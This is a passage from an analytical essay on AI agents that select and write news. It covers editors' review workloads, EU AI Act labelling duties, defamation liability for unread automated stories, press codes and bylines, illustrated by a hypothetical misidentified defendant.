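Accurate software could make the editor's job harder by leaving very few errors to find. In the invented example given earlier, a verifier let through 83 of 100 drafts, 2 of which were wrong. If an editor spent ten minutes reading each of the 83 and caught half of the remaining errors, it would take nearly 14 hours to stop one wrong story. An editor who approved all 83 without reading them would be right about 81, or 97.6%. A high approval rate therefore does not show whether an editor is reading the drafts carefully.

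A newsroom could measure how well human review works by planting known errors in some drafts and removing them before publication. If an editor finds 14 of 20 planted errors, a rough estimate is that review catches 70% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should include missing replies and misleading headlines as well as wrong numbers, since numbers are the easiest to check.

Review also comes late. If the agent has ranked the street-cleaning contract above the fire doors and drafted only the contract story, the editor can improve, delay or reject that story but has no fire-door story to approve. To control the choice of subject, the editor would have to look through the agenda, or at least the list of items the agent rejected, which takes time the agent was supposed to save.

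*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem in more general terms. It divides editorial authority into the right to decide, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. It argues that editors can gradually defer to a language model's judgement without anyone adopting a policy of doing so. An editor who approves every draft still has the right to decide, and probably the responsibility, but relies on the model for what is true. The paper interprets some 200 earlier works and does not measure how often this happens.

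### Twenty stories a day

How much an editor can check depends mainly on time. If a site produces 20 stories a day and an editor spends 10 minutes on each, reviewing them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. At 45 minutes each, it takes 15 hours a day, or 105 hours over a seven-day week, which is more than two and a half full-time jobs.

An editor with ten minutes could read a 300-word story, open its links, and compare the names and figures with the sources. That would probably catch a wrong rent figure in the library story. An editor with 45 minutes could also listen to the debate, check the vote against the recording, and ring the council leader. Only the longer check would be likely to show that the official minutes were wrong.

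Alaska News publishes about 20 items a day, but nobody outside the company seems to know how many people check them or for how long. One editor who spent an eight-hour day only checking items could give each about 24 minutes.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that Omar Billawala at Daily News spends four to six hours a day on three newspapers. If he spent all of that time checking, he could give 10 minutes each to 24 to 36 articles, or 45 minutes each to five to eight. That would be about ten quick checks per newspaper, or two or three thorough ones. He probably has less time for checking, because his hours also include instructing the agents. The number of articles he publishes is not public. Because the monthly fee is fixed, editors also have a reason to produce more articles, and each extra article adds to the checking.

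Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time journalists spend on verification a "verification tax". They say rewriting a story in the BBC's style takes about 30 minutes by hand. If software does it instantly and a journalist needs 10 minutes to compare the two versions, the BBC saves 20 minutes, but it saves nothing if the comparison takes 30. This task suits AI well because journalists can check the rewrite against the original story. A story an agent has researched from scratch has no such original, so checking it properly means repeating much of the research.

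### Alternatives to reviewing every story

One option for newsrooms that cannot check everything is to review by risk, so that editors read only the stories most likely to do harm. If an editor spends 45 minutes on each of the four riskiest stories out of 20, the work takes three hours. Spending 10 minutes on each of the other 16 brings the total to 5 hours and 40 minutes, which one person can do in a day. But somebody or something has to identify the risky stories. RuntimeWire leaves this to its agents, which can misjudge a story. A rule that a person must read every story naming a private individual is cruder but easier to enforce.

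Sampling means checking a random selection of stories. A newsroom can use it to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but most individual errors still reach readers. Suppose 2% of stories are wrong and an editor checks five of 20 stories each day. In a week of 35 checks, the chance of finding at least one wrong story is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Even if 100 checks in a row found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a fault that affects many stories, such as a broken transcription program, than at finding a single false allegation.

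The Guardian used a form of sampling before it released Storylines, an AI tool for its tag pages, which collect articles on one subject. Chris Moran told the trade site Digiday that 20 senior editors had each been asked to assess at least ten examples over two weeks. The data team used their comments to change the model. The tool was still running on only ten of some 27,000 tag pages. But a test before launch can only cover material that exists at the time, so a tool that handled last month's election coverage well may fail on the first day of a war.

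Moran also said the Guardian would keep the tool off certain kinds of tag page. Redazione Zero similarly bans crime and court reporting. A ban takes no time per story and is easy for outsiders to verify, but it gives no protection within the permitted subjects. A story about a school fair, for example, can still defame a head teacher. A ban also means missing important stories on the banned subject unless human reporters cover them.

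Business Insider restricts the material its chatbot can use instead of the subjects it can cover. The chatbot may draw only on archive stories that staff select and the piece of news they supply. This should reduce made-up claims, and an editor can check the draft against a short list of documents. However, the tool will repeat any mistake in the archive stories and cannot detect what has changed since they appeared.

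Correcting errors after publication takes the least work beforehand and depends most on readers. Somebody must notice the error, know where to report it and get an answer. Politico did not correct errors in its Live Summaries, even though it had a newsroom full of journalists who could see them. A correction also reaches only some of the people who read the original, which matters more when the error is about a person, such as the council leader's brother-in-law, than when it is about a museum's opening hours.

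| Method | Editor's time for 20 stories | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check of every story | 3 hours 20 minutes | Errors in the sources; stories the agent dropped |
| Thorough check of every story | 15 hours | Stories the agent dropped |
| Thorough check of the four riskiest | 3 hours | Errors in the other 16 |
| Thorough check of a random five | 3 hours 45 minutes | Most individual errors |
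| Ban on some subjects | None per story | Errors in permitted subjects; news in banned ones |
| Correction after publication | Depends on complaints | Errors nobody reports; harm already done |

### Machine-centric and human-centric newsrooms

Agnes Stenbom Swedling, a researcher who founded a foresight lab at the Nordic media company Schibsted, thinks newsrooms rely too much on human oversight. In her Reuters Institute essay *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, she argues that oversight does not scale as systems grow more complex and cannot work for personalised news. She borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame for errors beyond their control. An editor with 10 minutes for a story that needs 45 is in that position, and so is a reporter whose name McClatchy puts on a chatbot's text.

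She describes two ways of dividing the work, using company earnings as an example. In the machine-centric version, agents collect the filings, write the articles and distribute them, while journalists are there mainly to carry the liability. In the human-centric version, agents still write the basic reports, but they also flag unusual patterns and prepare summaries. Reporters then decide what is significant, interview people and investigate further.

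The distinction is useful because it covers what journalists do with the rest of their day, which a rule about approving drafts leaves open. But it is hard to apply from outside a newsroom. Reuters fits both descriptions, because its staff check the output of a system built for speed, as in the machine-centric version, and Galloni says the aim is to give reporters time for sources, as in the human-centric one. An outsider would need to know how many hours Reuters journalists spend on checking, and what the others do with the time they gain, to tell which description is more accurate. A newsroom with one editor for 20 stories could move from one version to the other by hiring two reporters, without changing the software.

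Stenbom Swedling believes most of the industry is moving towards the machine-centric version, often without intending to. The essay gives no data on this, and the cases are mixed. Politico's unedited summaries support her view, but The New York Times's AI team helps reporters search documents they could not otherwise have read.

Business Insider's pilot might have been a good test of whether an AI desk frees staff for more ambitious journalism, a question Heller raised in the memo, but the results do not seem to be public. A year later, in December 2026, the company announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff and organise itself around prominent journalists and specialised topics, according to The Straits Times' *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff as AI reshapes web traffic*. The report connects the cuts to falling traffic as AI-generated answers displace links in search results,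 not to the AI desk, so they do not show that the desk replaced anyone. Still, time saved on routine stories becomes time for reporting only if the publisher keeps the reporters. The McClatchy contract addresses this by forbidding the company to use AI to reduce staff hours.

The human-centric version also only partly solves the original problem, because its agents still write the basic earnings reports and the essay does not explain who checks them. Errors will reach readers, as they did at Politico, if nobody checks the reports. If reporters spend 10 minutes checking each of 20 reports, they will lose 3 hours and 20 minutes of the day they were supposed to spend on interviews.

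## Who answers for a story that an agent chose and wrote?

The publisher answers for a story that an agent chose and wrote. An agent can't pay damages, lose its job or appear before a press regulator, so anyone with a complaint has to find the person or company behind the agent. It is harder to say whether a publisher has done enough by accepting the blame for everything when nobody at the outlet decided to publish the story.

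Suppose a local site publishes court news automatically. Its agent reads a court list on which Martin Hale, 43, faces a charge of fraud. The defendant is a builder in the next town, but the agent searches for the name, finds a music teacher called Martin Hale on a school's website, and writes that the teacher is the defendant. The verifier has only the same two documents and passes the draft. The story goes live at 6.10 am, and by nine o'clock several parents have sent it to the head teacher, who suspends the teacher.

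### Why a capable agent might not be enough

Some people think journalists should keep making certain decisions however good agents become. They point out that publishing can harm people who never agreed to take the risk. In their view, the site owes Hale an account of how his name got into the story, a correction, and compensation for what he lost. Only a person or an organisation can provide these, because an agent has nothing to lose and can't bind anybody with a promise. They conclude that a person must make any decision that could harm someone like Hale.

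This argument still holds as the software improves, but following it then means accepting more avoidable errors. If agents named the wrong defendant once in 10,000 court stories and reporters did so once in 1,000, Hale would still be owed an explanation, and the agent's lower error rate would not explain why it printed his name. But a site that kept the work for reporters would harm ten people for every one the agent would have harmed, so anyone who shares a name with a defendant would have good reason to prefer the agent.

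The argument's final step is weak. If only people can answer for harm, somebody must answer for it afterwards, but that person need not have made the decision that caused it. Employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work, and manufacturers pay for faulty kettles that no manager ever saw. The argument needs a further premise, that nobody can properly answer for a decision that no person made.

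Sorrentino and colleagues help to test that premise. They say editorial responsibility requires someone identifiable to hold to account, a way to trace how the decision was made, and a way for the people it affects to contest it. A publisher can provide all three without having read the story, by naming someone responsible, keeping a log and handling complaints.

No editor approved the story, so the publisher cannot give Hale anyone's reason for running it. If an editor had, Hale could ask her why she thought a court list and a staff page were enough. She might defend her decision or admit that she hadn't thought about it. The log would show two documents, a matching name and a passing score. That may explain the error more accurately than an editor's memory would, and it would be more useful to Hale if he only wanted to know what went wrong. But the log would also confirm that nobody considered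 his reputation before using his name, which matters if he thinks somebody should have.

### Two publishers who accept the blame

Emilio Salmeri publishes Redazione Zero, where agents choose and publish the news without his approval. He told Kahn, "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." He also says the system has no authority to rule on its own errors, according to Arab48. Ryan Merket, who lets some RuntimeWire stories appear before he has read them, told Kahn that if a story is wrong or unfair, "it is my problem to fix". He puts his name on every article for that reason.

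News organisations that publish an agent's stories without reading each one could point out that newspaper editors do much the same. The editor of a daily paper with 150 items would need twelve and a half hours to read them all at five minutes each. She reads the front page, the leading articles and anything the lawyers are worried about. She still answers for the racing results and the letters page, and few people think she is evading her duty by not reading them.

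But other people have read what she hasn't. A reporter wrote the court story and a desk editor checked it, and either could have noticed that the court list gave no address. The editor can ask both for their reasons and discipline them if the reasons are bad. She has delegated the decision to people who are themselves accountable for it. At Redazione Zero, Salmeri sets the rules and no person handles a story before it is published.

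A newspaper website that carries agency copy unread is a closer comparison, although journalists at the agency will normally have read it. The Associated Press's automated earnings reports are closer still, if nobody checks them individually. But people wrote the templates for those reports in advance and knew roughly what the program could produce, whereas Salmeri does not know what his agents will write about a pension reform.

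Claudio Cerasa, who edits the Italian daily *Il Foglio*, has kept more of the decision about what to cover. In March 2025 his paper began a month-long supplement with 22 AI-generated articles a day, according to tportal's *AI mjesec dana uređivao talijanske novine*. Cerasa said the AI was not an editor, because editing implies responsibility. He told taz, in *Italienischer Chefredakteur über KI*, that every article in the AI pages, which now appear on Tuesdays, has started from a prompt he wrote himself. He can therefore say why *Il Foglio* took up each subject, even if the model chose the words. His method would not work for a site that publishes court news at six in the morning while its owner is asleep, because a person has to write each prompt.

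A publisher that accepts blame may also be unable to pay damages. According to Forward Future, RuntimeWire's system costs roughly 100 dollars a day to run, not counting Merket's own time. That is about 36,500 dollars a year, and defending a single libel claim can cost far more. If a small publisher has no insurance and few assets, a person in Hale's position may win the case and still recover very little. A newspaper's owner can dismiss an editor who keeps making bad decisions, but Merket is both founder and editor-in-chief of RuntimeWire, so the pressure on him has to come mainly from readers, courts and regulators.

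Answering for a system's rules is a real responsibility, but it is different from answering for each story. After an error, the publisher can correct the page, pay for the damage and change the rule. That is probably enough for a wrong museum opening time, but not for Hale, who needed somebody to stop the story before his employer saw it. Salmeri's own charter avoids the hardest cases because it bans crime and court reporting.

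### What Article 50(4) requires

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter a text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they did so. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must be met, so a publisher who takes full responsibility for unread text must still disclose the use of AI.

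Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed their formal adoption, and therefore their application, until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted.

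The guidelines treat public interest broadly. It includes the administration of justice, so it covers Hale's story. One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance and uses that authority in practice. The table applies these definitions to some common arrangements.

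| What happened to the text | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| Agents followed a published charter and nobody read the article | Yes; a policy alone does not count as review |
| A second AI system checked and edited it | Yes; automated review does not count |
| An editor corrected only the grammar | Yes |
| An editor checked the facts and could have rejected it, and the site names who is responsible | No |
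| An editor approved it, then an agent changed its substance | Yes; the later change cancels the exception |
| A chatbot wrote a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No; the Commission does not count this as published |

Redazione Zero's articles therefore need labels, however strict its charter is. An outlet that lets agents update approved stories could lose the exception without noticing. If an editor approves a report on the library lease and an agent adds a new rent figure that afternoon, the site must either label the story or have someone review it again. The labelling duty can also apply to an American site such as RuntimeWire if it directs or authorises distribution in the EU. Merket's byline would not count as review if nobody had read the story.

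Very quick checks are harder to classify. The Commission rules out cursory approval but lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and standards. A Reuters journalist who takes a few seconds to compare a profit figure with the company's announcement has checked a fact, and a one-line alert may contain nothing else to check. A few seconds would clearly not be enough for Hale's story.

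The guidelines also quote the European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law, which defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of what a media service publishes, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. EU law therefore distinguishes control from liability. Salmeri accepts liability, but the system makes the selection. He could reply that he controls the selection through his charter and his power to withdraw articles. The definition does not settle the matter, because that is a plausible reading of "effective control" and the Commission says editorial responsibility in the AI Act is a distinct concept.

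Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act allows unsupervised articles as long as they carry a label. Some critics have read the Act as stricter than it is. Key4biz's *We-News, il sito fatto solo con l'AI* argues that European rules allow no AI service without explicit professional supervision by a person. New York's FAIR News Act, as introduced in early 2026, would require both a label and human review before publication.

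Adding a label takes a publisher very little effort, while checking 20 stories a day can take hours, so many small sites can comply most easily by labelling everything. The penalties for them are also modest. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of 200,000 euros would pay at most 6,000 euros. Publishers can also sign a code of practice on AI-generated content, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have assessed as adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

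The label has to appear by the time a reader first sees the text, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. A notice above the story about Hale might have made some parents hesitate before forwarding it. But Article 50(4) only protects readers from being misled about who or what wrote a text, and gives Hale no correction or compensation. With a proper label, the site would have met this duty in full, even though the story told the town that an innocent man was facing trial.

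### Defamation by a publisher that did not read the story

Hale would have to rely mainly on defamation law, which protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. In England a newspaper can be liable even for an honest mistake. *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1939) closely resembles his case. The *Daily Express* had reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old Camberwell man, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of one Harold Newstead, but another man of that name and about that age also lived in Camberwell. The Court of Appeal held that the paper could be liable to this second man, although the jury awarded him only a farthing. Hale's claim looks stronger because the story identified him by his job and school.

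The site could not defend a defamation claim by saying that it had not read the story. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to people who took reasonable care and did not know that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The defence was meant for people such as printers and distributors, and it excludes the author, editor or publisher of the statement. The Act defines an editor as someone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for the content or for the decision to publish it. A publisher who tells everybody that he answers for every story therefore describes himself as someone who cannot use the defence.

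An English newspaper that gets a story wrong can sometimes rely on section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. It must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest, and that it reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Courts must make whatever allowance for editorial judgement they consider appropriate. At an automated site, nobody believed anything about the statement when it appeared. The owner could say he believed that publishing court news in general was in the public interest, but the section refers to the statement complained of. A newsroom that removes people from the decision may therefore lose this defence.

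The site could still limit the damage by making an offer of amends under the 1996 Act, which means offering a correction, an apology and compensation. The procedure suits an unread story because, if the claimant refuses the offer, the publisher can use it as a defence unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to the claimant and was both false and defamatory.

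American law depends more on fault. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make the media liable to private individuals without some fault, and most states require at least negligence. Hale's lawyers would look for carelessness in the site's rules. They might ask why the agent could name a defendant without a second identifying detail, such as an address, and whether the owner knew that the system confused people with similar names. Here the two kinds of responsibility nearly coincide, since a careless rule could make the owner liable for the story it produced. But if the rules were reasonable and the error was a rare accident, Hale might lose in America and win in England.

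If Hale were a councillor, the result could be stranger, because New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) requires a public official to prove "actual malice". This means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *The New York Times* had printed an advertisement without checking it against its own files, and the court said the claimant had to show that state of mind in the people at the newspaper responsible for publishing it. If nobody read the story, there may be nobody who had that state of mind, so a site might be safer when its owner reads less. The Supreme Court limited that advantage in Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), holding that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice. An owner who had received five complaints about mistaken identities and left the rule unchanged would be in a weak position.

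Courts have begun to rule on false statements by AI systems, but the cases have mostly involved the companies that make chatbots. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown negligence or damage. But in September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI because its chatbot Grok had posted a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

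The Georgia ruling would be of limited use to a news site. One journalist saw the answer about Walters, doubted it and did not publish it, while the story about Hale was published to a whole town as news. If the site argued that its label had warned readers about errors, as OpenAI had warned ChatGPT's users, it would be telling the court that no reasonable person would believe its reporting, an odd position for a newspaper. The court's finding on negligence may be more helpful to a publisher that can document careful testing.

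A publisher could also try to recover its losses from the model's supplier, although suppliers' contracts commonly leave customers responsible for how they use the output. Sorrentino and colleagues describe decision-making power moving from newsrooms to technology suppliers, but legal liability to people like Hale mostly stays with the newsroom.

### Press codes and a site without journalists

Complaining under a press code is usually quicker than going to court. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates many British newspapers, enforces an Editors' Code that makes editors and publishers responsible for everything they publish, including work by outside contributors. They must take care not to publish inaccurate information and correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. These rules apply to Hale's story whether a reporter or an agent wrote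 it. A site that published it without checking the defendant's identity would struggle to show that it had taken care.

IPSO can require a member to publish a correction, but a new site doesn't have to join. Redazione Zero promises an answer to complaints within 48 hours, which is faster than most regulators. Even that would be too slow for Hale, whose head teacher suspended him within three hours. An automated court site would need somebody who could take a story down as soon as someone complained, before anyone had decided whether the complaint was justified.

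Italy has a more formal system, which was invoked in 2026 against a site called We-News. La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* (2026) reports that Carlo Bartoli, president of the professional body that keeps the national register of journalists, filed a complaint with the communications regulator and the Ministry of Justice and asked them to consider seizing the site. According to the complaint, We-News presented itself as an ordinary news outlet but was not registered as one, had no identifiable journalists, and did not have the registered "responsible director" that Italian press law requires.

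The journalists' body said it objected to the disappearance of the person who takes civil, criminal and professional responsibility for what is published, not to AI as a tool. This accountability argument has force in Italian law because article 57 of the penal code can make the director of a periodical criminally liable for negligently failing to exercise the control needed to prevent crimes in its pages. The body also has an interest in the outcome, since the director would have to be on its register. Key4biz points out that We-News could have found a registered journalist willing to lend a name. That would satisfy the registration rule, but a director who never opened the site would not help a person it had wrongly accused.

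### Bylines and confidential sources

A byline identifies who wrote a story and, usually, who is responsible for it. In automated newsrooms, these tend to be different. Merket's name on every RuntimeWire story identifies who is responsible for it, but readers may assume that he wrote it or at least read it. A fuller credit could state that an AI system wrote the article, that Merket publishes it, and whether anyone reviewed it before publication.

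We-News, by contrast, put invented names on its articles. Fanpage.it's *Il caso del giornale senza giornalisti, dietro c'è solo un'intelligenza artificiale* found a weather reporter called Paolo De Luca and a court reporter called Luca Moretti, both described by the site as AI agents. One of Moretti's articles, about a death in Corsico, near Milan, seemed to be a rewrite of a newspaper report. Its picture showed a town by the sea, although Corsico is inland. De Luca's profile mentioned a supervising editorial team but named none of its members. The site named a publishing company, apparently based in Hong Kong, and a publication director, but Fanpage.it could not confirm who he was. Someone wrongly accused under Moretti's byline would see an author's name but have very little idea whom to contact.

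Under the Commission's guidelines, the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. But this is part of the exception from labelling, so Article 50(4) does not require it of a site that labels its text. Hale would find the contact details more useful than the label, because he needs a telephone number at nine o'clock.

Likewise, only a person or organisation can promise to protect a confidential source. The Editors' Code calls this a moral obligation, and a source who loses a job because an agent exposed them can hold only the publisher to it. Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act restricts when governments may force media companies and their staff to identify sources. It also covers people who might have this information through a regular or professional relationship with the company or its staff, which could include an AI supplier that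 stores a newsroom's logs. But the protection has exceptions, and it does not help a source whose name the system leaks by mistake.

The two duties can conflict. A newsroom needs a detailed record of what its agent read and from whom to explain a story to the person it harmed, but it may need to avoid having that record to protect a source. A reporter can manage this by keeping the source's name in a notebook and giving the agent only the claim, marked as coming from someone the reporter has met and believes. The agent then has to rely on the reporter's judgement of the source, and the reporter answers for that part of the story.
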